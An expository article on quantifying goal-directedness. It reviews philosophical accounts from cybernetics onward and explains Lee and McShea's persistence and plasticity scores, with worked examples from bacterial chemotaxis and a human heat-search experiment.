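# Measuring Degrees of Goal-Directedness: Numerical Metrics and Relative Qualitative Scales

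## What goal-directedness is and what measuring it requires

A system is goal-directed if its behavior tends toward some end state. Examples include bacteria swimming toward food, falcons chasing prey, people running errands and some machines. Philosophers took a strong interest in goal-directedness from the 1940s, when self-correcting devices such as thermostats and heat-seeking missiles were spreading through industry and warfare. Most asked what separates goal-directed systems from others. A smaller number of researchers treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and try to measure it.

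Lee and McShea (2020) introduce the subject with three examples in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. A homing torpedo steers by the sound of a target ship, and if a passing pod of whales draws it off course, it turns back toward the ship once the whales have gone. A bacterium swims toward a piece of sugar at the centre of a petri dish although small currents keep deflecting it. A student walking to class stops to greet a friend and then continues to the lecture hall. Each can also reach its goal from different starting points. The torpedo can start south or west of the ship, the bacterium at the edge of the dish or near the middle, and the student at the dining hall or the dormitory.

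### Persistence and plasticity

A system's trajectory is the sequence of positions or states it passes through. Persistence is the system's tendency to return to a trajectory toward its goal after something pushes it off. Plasticity is its tendency to find such a trajectory from many starting points.

The philosopher Tugby (2024) gives somewhat tighter definitions in *The property of goal-directedness*. He also counts a system as plastic if it reaches the same outcome by alternative causal paths, and he defines a disturbance as anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated for it. These definitions also apply to systems that hold a state steady without moving anywhere. For example, the human body keeps its temperature near 37°C in many climates (plasticity) and corrects for a sudden chill (persistence).

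The ideas of plasticity and persistence come from the middle of the twentieth century. According to Lee and McShea, Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be flexible, modifying its behaviour to reach its target. In 1953, R. B. Braithwaite proposed that plasticity distinguishes goal-directed systems. Ernest Nagel, whose lectures on the subject were republished in a 1979 collection, required both plasticity and persistence.

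These writers treated the two properties as tests that a system passes or fails. Lee and McShea turn them into quantities. One is how much more often than chance a system moves toward its goal. The other is how little its path lengthens, beyond what the added distance requires, as it starts further away.

### Behavioural and mechanistic accounts

An observer can establish persistence and plasticity by watching a system from outside. On a behavioural account of goal-directedness, any system that shows both qualifies. On a mechanistic account, the behaviour must also come from the right kind of inner workings, and philosophers have proposed several candidates for what those are.

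One account of goal-directedness is based on negative feedback. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) described behaviour that is continually corrected by the remaining distance between a system and its goal. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*). The three sorted behaviour into levels and denied that every machine has a purpose. A clock runs in an orderly way but not toward any final condition, and a gun can be fired at random, whereas pursuing a target is intrinsic to how a target-seeking torpedo operates. They allowed that some actions are too quick to correct along the way. For example, a snake striking at a frog gets no visual report from the frog once the strike has begun. But they held that "some signals from the goal are necessary" at some time for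 a system to attain it.

Commentators disagree about how to classify this paper. Lee and McShea place it with the mechanistic accounts, because feedback is a mechanism. Rosenblueth and colleagues called their own method behavioristic, meaning that it examines a thing's outputs and how they relate to its inputs, but not its internal structure. Tugby also classes them as behavioristic, alongside Braithwaite. The disagreement is understandable, because feedback is a loop inside a device but also shows in how the device's outputs respond to its inputs.

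Nagel's account is more plainly about how a system's parts are organised. In his view, a system is goal-directed because when a disturbance changes some parts, others respond to cancel the effect. For example, when a torpedo's target ship moves, the sound reaches the torpedo from a different angle, and several components react in a coordinated way to turn the rudder.

In *Teleological and Teleonomic, a New Analysis* (1974), the biologist Ernst Mayr reserved the word "teleonomic" for processes directed by an internal program, such as the instructions in DNA that guide an egg's development. The program exists before the process starts, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. He used "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end through natural laws alone, such as a rock falling to the ground. In *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), he also distinguished goals from mere endpoints, such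 as the end of a rainstorm.

Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows a program, yet nobody would call it goal-directed. He also argued that people judge a process to be goal-directed without seeing its program, so the judgement must rest on something else. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this second argument weak because it confuses how one can tell that a process is goal-directed with what makes it so. The distinction matters for measurement because a score computed from trajectories could be a good detector of goal-directedness even if the property itself consists in something internal.

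### The ball in a bowl and the missing goal

A long-standing objection to behavioural accounts is that they count too many systems as goal-directed. A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone knocks it away, it rolls back. It is plastic and persistent with respect to the bottom, yet few people would say the ball has a goal. The same is true of a pendulum coming to rest and many other physical systems that settle into equilibrium.

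Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, goes through the possible readings of this condition and finds a counterexample or a fatal cost for each:

- Suppose the system needs at least two independent variables. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band, which changes length with the temperature, then qualifies.
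- Suppose it needs two independent restoring forces. A steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it has gravity and magnetism, so it qualifies as well.
- Suppose the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces. This shuts out the pendulums, but it also shuts out most real goal-directed systems, which work precisely by matching each disturbance with an equal correction.
- Suppose, finally, that the match must come from the system's own structure, so that it disappears when someone takes the system apart. That is true of a steam engine and the governor that regulates its speed. It is also true of a ball and a bowl, since smashing the bowl ends the rolling back.

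Bedau concludes that the problem is the attempt to give a purely quantitative, value-free account of goal-directedness at all. If he is right, no calculation on trajectories alone will show that the torpedo and the ball differ in kind.

Another response is to accept that the ball is goal-directed. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, hold that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that the ball is minimally goal-directed because it is so simple. Nagel had rejected this move because a term that covers nearly every process no longer distinguishes anything. His objection is weaker against a graded concept, since temperature is a useful concept even though nearly every object has one. But whoever builds the scale must place the ball well below the bacterium, even though the ball reaches its "goal" very reliably.

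Mechanistic accounts mostly avoid this problem but have a different one. Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people pursue things that do not exist, as knights did when they searched for the Holy Grail and alchemists did when they searched for the philosopher's stone. Nonexistent objects cannot send signals that correct a search, so negative feedback from the goal cannot be essential to goal-directedness. Douglas Ehring later raised a related difficulty for Nagel, who required that a system be able to adjust itself to reach its goal. No system can do this when the goal is impossible.

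One reply is that the knight is guided by a mental picture of the Grail, and the picture does exist. Okasha describes a family of accounts that explain goal-directed behaviour in this way, starting from an agent's intention. They would handle the case of the Grail, but Nagel objected that they cannot account for organisms without beliefs or intentions, or for inanimate systems. This would exclude both the bacterium and the torpedo.

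In another of Scheffler's examples, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Tugby explains that the cat's behaviour fits the goal of catching a bird as well as it fits the goal of catching a mouse. When a system never reaches its goal, measuring its visible behaviour may not be enough to identify that goal. Tugby considers identifying the goal by what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, and argues that the most obvious versions of this approach either face counterexamples or become empty. An experimenter can at least release a mouse and observe what the cat does.

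### From "whether" to "how much"

Decades of this work produced no agreed set of necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness. Philosophers turned increasingly to the related concept of biological function, a shift Okasha attributes partly to the decline of cybernetics. In 1961, Nagel had already called it at least an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an identifiable objective basis. Suppes (2012) quotes the passage in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*. Nagel noted that physicists before Newton had regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed.

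Lee and McShea postpone defining goal-directedness. They take systems that nearly everyone agrees are goal-directed and measure how goal-directed each one is, hoping the measurements will eventually inform a definition. Everyday cases give some support to treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Sunflowers tracking the sun and moths flying toward a light seem to vary in how strongly they respond, and a person driving home after work is more intent on getting there at some moments than at others. Lee and McShea acknowledge that their scores cannot by themselves establish whether a system is goal-directed, and they propose no cut-off above which it would be.

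### What a measurement needs

The first requirement is a system with a boundary, which can be drawn in more than one place. A researcher can study a ball alone or together with its bowl, a single bacterium or a population, a whole mammal or only the kidneys and muscles that keep its blood at about 90 per cent water.

The measurer also has to specify a goal. A bacterium may seek both light and food, and its score will differ between the two. Its pursuit of one also interferes with measuring its pursuit of the other. Lee and McShea's method requires the experimenter to know the goal's location in advance, so even the cat at the mousehole would be difficult to measure.

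Measuring goal-directedness also requires a state space, the set of all states the system could be in, with a notion of distance between them. For the bacterium, this is ordinary space. For a house with a thermostat, it is a line of temperatures, and the distance to the goal is the number of degrees between the current temperature and the setting. For a person working out a problem in their head, it would have to be a space of thoughts, and Lee and McShea admit that it is not obvious how to define one. Without a distance, "closer to the goal" and any scores that depend on it are meaningless.

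Raw behaviour is hard to interpret without a reference case. A particle that is equally likely to move left or right along a line moves toward any given goal half the time, so a creature that does the same has shown no sign of pursuing that goal. Lee and McShea therefore measure persistence by comparing a system with a random mover. For plasticity, they use a perfect mover that heads straight for the goal, because random paths vary too much in length to provide a stable baseline.

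### Kinds of scale

Finally, the numbers must have a meaning, which depends on the kind of scale they belong to. The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Its members had debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, without reaching agreement. One of them maintained that a quantitative law of sensation was meaningless until somebody explained what adding one sensation to another would mean.

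Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. He held that different rules produce different kinds of scales, and he distinguished four.

| Scale | Everyday example | What it lets one say | Changes that leave it intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Same or different | Swapping any numerals for others, one for one |
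| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | More, less or equal | Any change that preserves the order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit; calendar dates | How one difference compares with another | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant |
| Ratio | Length, weight, a count of eggs | How many times as much | Multiplying by a positive constant |

Suppose a researcher gives the ball in the bowl a 1, the bacterium a 2 and the student a 3. On a nominal scale, these numbers are just labels. On an ordinal scale, they rank the student above the bacterium and the bacterium above the ball, and 1, 5 and 400 would give the same ranking. On an interval scale, they mean that the difference between the ball and the bacterium equals the difference between the bacterium and the student. They mean that the student is three times as goal-directed as the ball only on a ratio scale, which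 has a true zero. A reader can't tell which scale is in use from the numbers alone and has to look at how the researcher arrived at them.

The kind of scale also limits which calculations are meaningful. The median, the middle value in a list, makes sense for ordinal scores. The mean assumes equal steps, so strictly it needs an interval scale. Psychologists constantly averaged ordinal scores anyway, often with useful results. Stevens did not want to forbid this, but he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Statisticians have argued over his scheme ever since, and Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objects to using it to guide the design of statistical software. The scheme is still useful for checking which claims a goal-directedness score can support.

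### Accuracy and consistency

Stevens added that a scale's type does not determine how good it is. A score is accurate if it tracks the property it is meant to measure, which testing specialists call validity. It is consistent if it stays the same when someone repeats the measurement or uses another reasonable method, which they call reliability. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is consistent but inaccurate.

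A bathroom scale can be checked against a standard weight, but goal-directedness has no such standard. Okasha observes that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they already knew which phenomena were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against that knowledge. A numerical score has to be tested the same way. It should be close to zero for something that moves at random, and it should rank clear cases in an order that informed people accept. This test doesn't work for disputed cases. A small positive score for the ball in the bowl would be correct according to Babcock and McShea but a mistake according to Nagel.

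Consistency is easier to examine, since it requires no agreement about what goal-directedness is. Researchers can repeat the experiment, record positions every second instead of every half-second, or measure distance along a grid instead of in a straight line, and check whether the score changes. A score can legitimately change with the environment. Lee and McShea compare goal-directedness to biological fitness, which depends on the environment as much as on the organism, so a bacterium that scores higher where the food signal is stronger may really be more goal-directed there. But if the score changes when only the method of measurement has changed, the measure is inconsistent.

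## How Lee and McShea score persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea's method starts from records of where a system was at successive moments. The records can come from many runs by one individual or from the paths of many similar individuals. The experimenter uses them to calculate two scores, P for persistence and Q for plasticity.

The method suits goals that lie outside the system, stay roughly in place and attract the system, so it does not cover a rabbit running away from a fox. The system's way of responding to its surroundings must also stay stable throughout a run, because a change partway through would make the scores meaningless.

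### Persistence

Lee and McShea argue that measuring persistence, which is about recovering from disturbances, does not require the experimenter to record each disturbance and what followed it. Once the whales have drawn the torpedo off course, it matters only whether the torpedo now heads for the ship, not how it reached its current location. They therefore treat persistence as the tendency to move toward the goal from any point, so every move is evidence about it.

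The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a region in which conditions are roughly uniform.
2. Count all the moves the system made there (N).
3. Count the good moves, meaning those that reduced the distance to the goal (G).
4. Divide G by N to get the share of good moves.
5. Work out the chance rate R, which is the probability that a randomly moving system would make a good move in that region, and calculate P:

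P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

The numerator is how far the share of good moves exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. P is 1 if every move is good and 0 if the system does no better than chance. A move counts as good if it ends closer to the goal, whatever its size.

Intermediate values of P can be read as the share of moves on which a system steers perfectly, if it moves at random on the rest. For example, if a system steers perfectly on 30 per cent of its moves, its expected share of good moves is 0.3 + 0.7R, and the formula gives P = 0.3 whatever R is.

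On a line without boundaries, one of the two available moves leads toward the goal, so R is ½ and the formula becomes (G/N − ½) / ½, or 2G/N − 1. A system that makes 75 good moves out of 100 scores 0.5, one that makes 50 scores 0, and one that makes 45 scores −0.1. Lee and McShea treat negative values as random variation, because a system attracted to its goal should never be expected to do worse than chance.

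The formula is undefined when R is 1. Next to the end of a line, for example, the only possible move may be toward the goal. A random mover and a perfect one both make that move, so G/N is also 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Behaviour at that spot contains no information about the goal.

### The chance rate on a grid

Working out R takes more care in two dimensions. Lee and McShea illustrate this with a 6×6 grid on which a system can move only along the lines, one point at a time. They mark a goal and four locations.

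| Location | Possible moves | Good moves | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the open and in line with the goal | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B, in a corner | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C, on an edge | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D, in the open and not in line with the goal | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

The chance rate is lower at A than at D, even though no boundary restricts the system at A, because the system cannot move diagonally. Two different moves bring it closer from D, but only the move straight along the line does so from A.

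The same behaviour can therefore get different persistence scores in different places. A system that makes good moves half the time scores 0 at D, 0.25 at C and 0.33 at A, and its score at B is undefined.

An experimenter will usually want one value for a whole region, which requires an average R. If the system makes the same number of moves at each of the four locations, the average is (0.25 + 1 + 0.33 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.52. An experimenter who sorts moves by distance from the goal would combine A and C, which are both two steps away. With one move at each, the average R is 0.29. If the system then makes four more moves at C, the average becomes (0.25 × 1 + 0.33 × 5) / 6, or 0.317. The chance rate for a region depends on where the system went as well as on the layout of the grid.

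Averaging also solves the corner problem. Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by N gives (G − E) / (N − E), where E is the number of good moves expected by chance. A forced move at B adds one to each of G, N and E, so it cancels out. The experimenter can therefore leave corner moves in the data for a larger region without inflating the score.

### What else steers the system

Lee and McShea use the term "teleologically relevant conditions" for everything in the surroundings that makes a system's trajectory depart from randomness. These conditions include the goal and whatever spreads out from it to guide the system, such as a chemical gradient, as well as boundaries, rules of movement and outside forces. In McShea's earlier work, they together form a "field" that directs the system. For someone groping along a wall for a light switch in a dark room, the field is the shape of the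 wall. The persistence and plasticity scores can be used without accepting this theory.

Many environmental differences are irrelevant. If the water in a tube changes colour along its length but the bacteria swimming through it don't respond to the colour, the experimenter can ignore the change.

Other conditions would distort the score. A bacterium near the edge of a petri dish with food at the centre will tend to move toward the food whether or not the food attracts it, because the edge blocks many of the other directions. If the experimenter assumed that R was one half everywhere, the bacterium would seem more persistent than it is. One remedy is to calculate separate values of R for bacteria near the edge and those further in.

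A force that acts equally everywhere is simpler to handle. Suppose a magnetic field pulls bacteria away from the food, so that a bacterium indifferent to food would approach it on only 40 per cent of its moves. R is then 0.4, and a bacterium that approaches on half its moves scores 0.17 instead of 0. Lee and McShea do not calculate R for forces like this, or for a driver who avoids busy roads on the way home, but they see no difficulty in principle. In practice, someone would have to find out how an indifferent bacterium or driver would behave under the same conditions, which cannot be worked out from geometry alone.

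The conditions to factor out depend on the goal the experimenter is studying. If a bacterium seeks both food and light, the same trajectory can yield two different but correct persistence scores, one with the effect of light factored out and one with the effect of food factored out.

Sometimes the experimenter has to divide the space even though only the goal is steering the system. In Lee and McShea's example, a blindfolded person in a large field is looking for an open box of pizza and can't smell it from more than 10 metres away. Even if the smell fades at the same rate across the whole field, making the field physically uniform, the person's persistence is zero beyond 10 metres. The experimenter therefore divides the field into ring-shaped bands around the pizza and scores each one separately.

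Scoring all the moves together would be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose the person makes 200 moves inside the 10-metre circle, 160 of them good, and 800 outside it, 400 of them good. With R at one half, persistence is 0.6 inside and 0 outside. Combining all the moves gives 0.12, which doesn't match the person's behaviour in either area. The combined score would be even lower if the search began further away, although the person's sense of smell was the same.

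### Plasticity

Reaching the goal from many starting points is a poor test of plasticity because a random mover can often do it. Codling, Plank and Benhamou (2008) show in *Random walk models in biology* that a random walker moving along a line without a preferred direction is certain to reach any given point eventually. A walker that tends to drift away from the point can still reach it, but the probability falls exponentially as the starting distance or drift speed increases.

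Lee and McShea therefore measure how much longer the path becomes as the system starts further from the goal. A perfect traveller in open space goes straight to the goal, so its path length equals its starting distance. On a graph of path length against starting distance, its runs lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. A less direct traveller has a steeper line.

To calculate Q, the experimenter groups the trajectories by starting distance and finds the median path length in each group. The next step is to fit a straight line to these medians, forcing it through the origin. If S is the slope of that line, then

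Q = 1/S

A perfect traveller scores 1, and the score approaches 0 as paths become longer. Suppose an animal makes three runs from each of three distances:

| Starting distance | Path lengths | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 13, 15 and 40 m | 15 m |
| 20 m | 26, 30 and 80 m | 30 m |
| 30 m | 40, 45 and 120 m | 45 m |

The medians lie on a line with a slope of 1.5, so Q is 0.67. Using means instead would give a slope of about 2.27 and a Q of 0.44, because one long detour in each group pulls the mean up. Path lengths are naturally skewed this way because a path can't be shorter than the straight line to the goal but can be any amount longer. Lee and McShea prefer medians because such outliers affect medians less.

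An experimenter can limit the graph to distances that make biological sense, such as the radius over which a food gradient extends, or compare the angles of the fitted lines instead of their slopes. Unlike P, Q has no correction for boundaries and other features of the space. Lee and McShea think such a correction would be conceptually straightforward but do not develop it.

A random mover could not serve as the reference case for Q as it does for P, because its path lengths vary too much. Codling and colleagues' formula for the time a random mover takes to reach a goal implies that, without drift, the average time is infinite. The median is finite but grows with the square of the starting distance, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the typical path. No single slope therefore describes a random mover, whereas a perfect traveller's slope is always 1.

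### Whether the two scores can come apart

A perfect traveller scores high on both P and Q, and a random mover scores low on both. In the simplest setting, the two measure the same thing. If a system moves along an open line in steps of equal length and reaches the goal from d steps away, its good moves must outnumber its bad ones by exactly d. The formula for persistence, 2G/N − 1, equals good moves minus bad moves, divided by all moves, so P equals d/N. Since N is also the length of the path, d/N is the starting distance divided by the path length, which is what Q estimates.

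Lee and McShea offer a thought experiment in which the scores diverge. One person always has the goal in mind but pursues it inefficiently, in fine zigzags, so that nearly every move brings them closer, but only slightly. Another person rarely thinks about the goal and mostly makes small, aimless moves, but occasionally focuses and heads straight for it in a long burst.

Suppose both people start 100 metres from the goal and the chance rate is one half. The plodder takes one-metre steps, 95 per cent of which reduce the distance to the goal by 10 centimetres, while the rest increase it by the same amount. P is therefore 0.9. The average net gain is 9 centimetres per step, so the plodder walks about 1,100 metres to cover 100, and Q is about 0.09 if the ratio is the same from other distances. The other person makes 90 random moves of 10 centimetres each, half of them good, and 10 bursts of 10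 metres each towards the goal. This makes 55 of the 100 moves good, so P is 0.1. The whole path is 109 metres long, so Q is about 0.92.

The scores diverge because P counts moves and Q adds up distances. If the experimenter counts each burst as one move, the scores can differ widely when some moves make much more progress than others. The example shows that the two formulas are not equivalent, but not how often they diverge in real systems. On that question, Lee and McShea cite their experiments, in which bacteria and a person also had contrasting pairs of scores.

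Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness may be a composite, as some psychologists believe intelligence is, and that persistence and plasticity may not be its only parts. Another might be "stick-to-it-iveness", their term for how steady a system's persistence is over time. They offer no rule for combining the parts into a total, so if one system has the higher P and another the higher Q, the method does not determine which is more goal-directed.

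Lee and McShea decline to set a cut-off or define goal-directedness, but they do not rule out that a definition will eventually emerge from the measurements, perhaps as a threshold on the persistence scale or a critical combination of the two scores. They also say that persistence and plasticity could be measured in other ways, for instance by weighting each move by its angle to the goal instead of counting it simply as good or bad.

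### Older measures of movement

Biologists had been measuring directed movement for decades before these formulas appeared. In *Source of Substances Attracting Polymorphonuclear Leukocytes to Bacteria* (1938), Dixon and McCutcheon studied whether bacteria attract white blood cells. They placed a clump of bacteria on a glass slide, surrounded it with clotted plasma and traced the paths of rabbit cells under a microscope for 15 minutes. For each cell, they divided how much closer it got to the bacteria by the length of its path. One cell travelled 75 microns and went from 123 microns away from the clump to 78, a gain of 45 microns, so it scored 45/75, or +0.6. A cell moving straight toward the bacteria would score +1, and one moving straight away would score −1.

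This measure is now called the chemotaxis index or chemotactic index, and *Perspective on Interdisciplinary Approaches on Chemotaxis*, a 2025 review, still defines it the same way. A similar measure, the straightness index, divides the straight-line distance between the start and end of a path by the path's length. It doesn't require a goal, so a cell swimming directly away from food would still score 1.

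| Measure | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence (P) | Share of good moves, corrected for chance | 0 at chance, 1 at most |
| Plasticity (Q) | 1 divided by the slope of path length against starting distance | Above 0, up to 1 |
| Chemotaxis index | Distance gained on the source divided by path length | −1 to +1 |
| Straightness index | Distance from start to end divided by path length | 0 to 1 |

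Lee and McShea's scores overlap heavily with these indices. On an open line with equal steps, P is identical to the chemotaxis index. For a single run that ends at the goal, the straightness index is the starting distance divided by the path length, and Q in effect summarizes that ratio over many runs. Lee and McShea acknowledge the overlap and cite earlier work close to their measure of persistence, including Peter Turchin's method for comparing how often caterpillars turn toward or away from an attractor at different distances. In their view, the new step is to treat such measures as measures of goal-directedness and connect them with the philosophical debate.

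Q avoids one known weakness of the straightness index. Codling and colleagues explain that the index works well for goal-directed paths but is unreliable for undirected ones. A random walker's distance from its starting point grows only with the square root of the number of steps, while its path length grows in proportion to the number of steps. In two dimensions, the index is therefore about 0.09 after 100 steps and 0.009 after 10,000, although the walker behaves the same way throughout. Because Q uses only paths that end at the goal, it does not depend on when an observer stops watching a wandering system. Hu, Becker and Willits (2023) note in *Quantification of cell migration* that both older indices also depend on the time between recorded positions.

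P differs from the older indices most clearly in its correction for chance. Dixon and McCutcheon dealt with chance by repeating their procedure without bacteria. The 162 control cells averaged +0.15 instead of zero, while the 184 cells that had bacteria to move toward averaged +0.53. Correcting the higher figure as P corrects a share of good moves would reduce it to about 0.45. This kind of control captures influences that nobody has identified, which a chance rate calculated from a map would miss.

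"Persistence" has another meaning in this older literature. In studies of random walks, it is the tendency to keep moving in the same direction, whatever that direction is. A bacterium swimming steadily away from food is highly persistent in this sense but not at all in Lee and McShea's. The two properties can change in opposite directions. *Directed migration of cancer cells*, a 2026 review, describes cells following a gradient of the signalling protein TGF-β. As the gradient became stronger, the cells' chemotactic index rose significantly while their tendency to keep the same direction fell slightly.

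## What the method found for bacteria and for a person

Lee and McShea tried their scores on two sets of paths. One came from film of bacteria swimming in a channel, and the other from a person feeling for a hidden source of heat with one finger. The bacteria made about 265,000 moves and the person made 917.

### Bacteria in a chemical gradient

The film of the bacteria, *Escherichia coli*, came from an experiment that Micali, Colin and colleagues (2017) describe in *Drift and behavior of E. coli cells*. The experimenters joined two reservoirs by a channel 2 millimetres long and put MeAsp in one of them. MeAsp is a chemical that attracts the bacteria although they cannot digest it. The MeAsp spread along the channel until its concentration decreased steadily from one end to the other.

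*E. coli* swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its straight runs last longer when the concentration of an attractant is rising, so its path is a random walk with a slight bias toward the attractant, even though it does not steer.

Lee and McShea used only each bacterium's position along the channel, on a scale from 0, where there was the most MeAsp, to 1022, where there was the least. The units appear to be the camera's pixels, which would make the filmed stretch about 0.7 millimetres long. They discarded tracks shorter than two seconds, recorded a position every half-second and counted a move as good if it ended nearer to 0 than it began. They divided the scale into ten bands of 100 units and a last one of 22. Nothing blocked the bacteria in either direction, so Lee and McShea set the chance rate R at 0.5 throughout.

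In the nine bands between 100 and 1000, P ranged from 0.03 to 0.05. In the band from 400 to 500, 14,329 of 27,560 moves were good, or 52 per cent, which gives a P of 0.04. With this many moves, even that small excess is unlikely to be luck. If every move were independent, chance would typically shift P by only about 0.006. The real uncertainty is larger, because successive half-second moves often belong to the same straight run, but P was positive in all nine bands. Values for single days varied more. In the band from 100 to 200, P was 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02 on the three days of the experiment. Lee and McShea detected no significant difference between the days and combined them.

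The scores were low partly because the gradient was gentle. A bacterium heading straight for the MeAsp at the average swimming speed of 11.8 microns per second would meet a rise in concentration of only about 0.3 per cent in half a second. The way *E. coli* swims also limits how well it can do. In simulations by Micali and colleagues, random jostling kept turning the cells off course, and their average progress up the gradient never exceeded about 3.3 microns per second, less than a third of the swimming speed, however steep the gradient was.

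The scores may also be too low because the film may have included drifting particles, such as cells that had lost the filaments they swim with. Micali and colleagues separated these from the swimming bacteria before calculating how fast the swimmers advanced, but Lee and McShea mention no such step. Any drifting particles left in Lee and McShea's data would have pulled P toward zero.

The two end bands look different, with P at −0.008 in the band with the most MeAsp and 0.157 in the narrow band with the least. Lee and McShea attribute both values to the edges of the camera's view. A bacterium that starts near 0 and swims toward the MeAsp soon leaves the view, and the two-second rule then removes its track, so some moves toward the MeAsp are missing from the data. At the other end, some moves away from the MeAsp are missing because the last band is only about 15 microns wide, and a bacterium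 can swim straight across it in 1.3 seconds.

To measure plasticity, they drew an arbitrary goal line at 300 and used the tracks that started within 100 units of it on the low-MeAsp side and reached it. They grouped these tracks by starting distance in steps of 10 units. The line through the groups' median path lengths had a slope of 1.401 (standard error 0.136), so Q was 0.714. With the goal line at 100, the slope was 1.994 (standard error 0.140) and Q was 0.502. An extra 10 units of starting distance therefore added about 14 units to the typical path when the goal line was at 300, and about 20 when it was at 100.

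### A person searching for heat

For the second demonstration, Lee and McShea drew a grid of 17 by 9 points, about 2.5 centimetres apart, on a metal plate and hid a heat source under a randomly chosen point. Once the heat had spread into a steady pattern, a person who did not know where the source was put a finger on the central point and moved it along the grid lines, one point at a time, until they found the source. The person could see the grid but could detect the heat only by touch. They did 40 searches, with the source in a new place each time, and on average first felt the heat 3.92 grid units (about 10 centimetres) from the source.

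A move was good if it reduced the straight-line distance to the source. Lee and McShea sorted the moves into bands of distance one unit wide and averaged the chance rate within each band. Between 3 and 4 units from the source, the person made 120 moves, of which 85 were good, and the average chance rate was 0.4417. The share of good moves was 0.7083, so

P = (0.7083 − 0.4417) / (1 − 0.4417) = 0.478

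The other bands work the same way:

| Distance from source (units) | Moves | Good moves | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 136 | 89 | 0.379 | 0.44 |
| 2–3 | 154 | 101 | 0.436 | 0.39 |
| 3–4 | 120 | 85 | 0.442 | 0.48 |
| 4–5 | 92 | 54 | 0.458 | 0.24 |
| 5–6 | 132 | 72 | 0.466 | 0.15 |
| 6–7 | 68 | 40 | 0.466 | 0.23 |
| 7–8 | 53 | 32 | 0.469 | 0.25 |
| 8–9 | 38 | 19 | 0.452 | 0.09 |
| 9–10 | 34 | 18 | 0.468 | 0.12 |
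| 10–11 | 31 | 19 | 0.481 | 0.25 |
| 11–12 | 21 | 13 | 0.484 | 0.26 |
| 12–13 | 8 | 4 | 0.521 | −0.04 |
| 13–14 | 10 | 4 | 0.517 | −0.24 |
| 14–15 | 11 | 8 | 0.492 | 0.46 |
| 15–16 | 7 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.71 |
| 16–17 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

Up to 12 units, P lies between about 0.09 and 0.48. Beyond that, the values vary erratically because each is based on only 2 to 11 moves. Between 13 and 14 units, one more good move would have raised P from −0.24 to −0.03. The perfect score in the last row is based on two moves, and a random mover would get both right a quarter of the time.

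The high values beyond 14 units also have a second cause. Every search began at the centre of the plate, and the source was never more than about 9 units from there, so a person 14 units away must have wandered to one end of the plate while the source lay near the other. If they then turn back from the edge they can see and head for the part of the plate they haven't tried, they will usually approach the source without knowing where it is. R doesn't correct for this, because it accounts only for moves that the edge makes impossible, not for those a sensible searcher would avoid.

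The same bias probably affects the whole table. Combining the published counts gives a P of 0.43 within 4 units of the source and 0.20 beyond. If the person had been moving at random before feeling any heat, P beyond 4 units should have been close to zero. Some of the excess may come from searches in which the person felt the heat from further away than average. Lee and McShea attribute the excess mainly to systematic searching and say that a better chance rate could in principle correct for it.

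The person's plasticity was low. The slope was 5.673, with a standard error of 0.793, so each extra unit of starting distance added nearly six steps to the typical search, and Q was 0.176. (Lee and McShea give 0.181 in their discussion, apparently in error.) Q was low partly because they measured starting distance in a straight line but path length in steps along the grid. A source 3 units across and 4 up is 5 units away but takes at least 7 steps to reach. Measuring along the grid lengthens a perfect path by at most 41 per cent, so correcting for it would raise Q to no more than 0.25.

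### Whether goal-directedness comes in degrees

Lee and McShea conclude from these results that goal-directedness is continuous. The person's persistence changed with distance from the heat rather than being either 0 or 1, and the bacteria's plasticity changed with the concentration of MeAsp.

The scores were almost certain to include intermediate values. P is calculated from a share of moves, so any system that is neither perfect nor random gets a value in between, even if it works like a switch. If the person steered well whenever they could feel the heat and searched blindly whenever they could not, averages over 40 searches would still include intermediate values, because they first felt the heat at different distances in different searches. The data fit this explanation about as well as they fit a smooth change. P shows no trend across the three bands nearest the source and then falls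 by half in the next one, although the samples are too small to establish a sharp step.

How much this matters depends on what goal-directedness is. On a behavioural account, a change in how reliably the person approaches the source is a change in goal-directedness, whatever caused it. On a mechanistic account, one could argue that the person had the same goal and abilities throughout, and only the available information changed.

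A more convincing test would alter one condition in small steps and check whether the score changes with it. The cancer cells described earlier come closer to this because their chemotactic index rose as the TGF-β gradient became stronger. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) also reject the idea that goal-directedness is all or nothing, but they argue from theory and examples. They describe the complexity of human wanting as "light years beyond a bacterium in a food gradient" without quantifying the difference.

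### Whether it has more than one component

The second conclusion is that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components. The bacteria combined low persistence with high plasticity, and the person showed the reverse.

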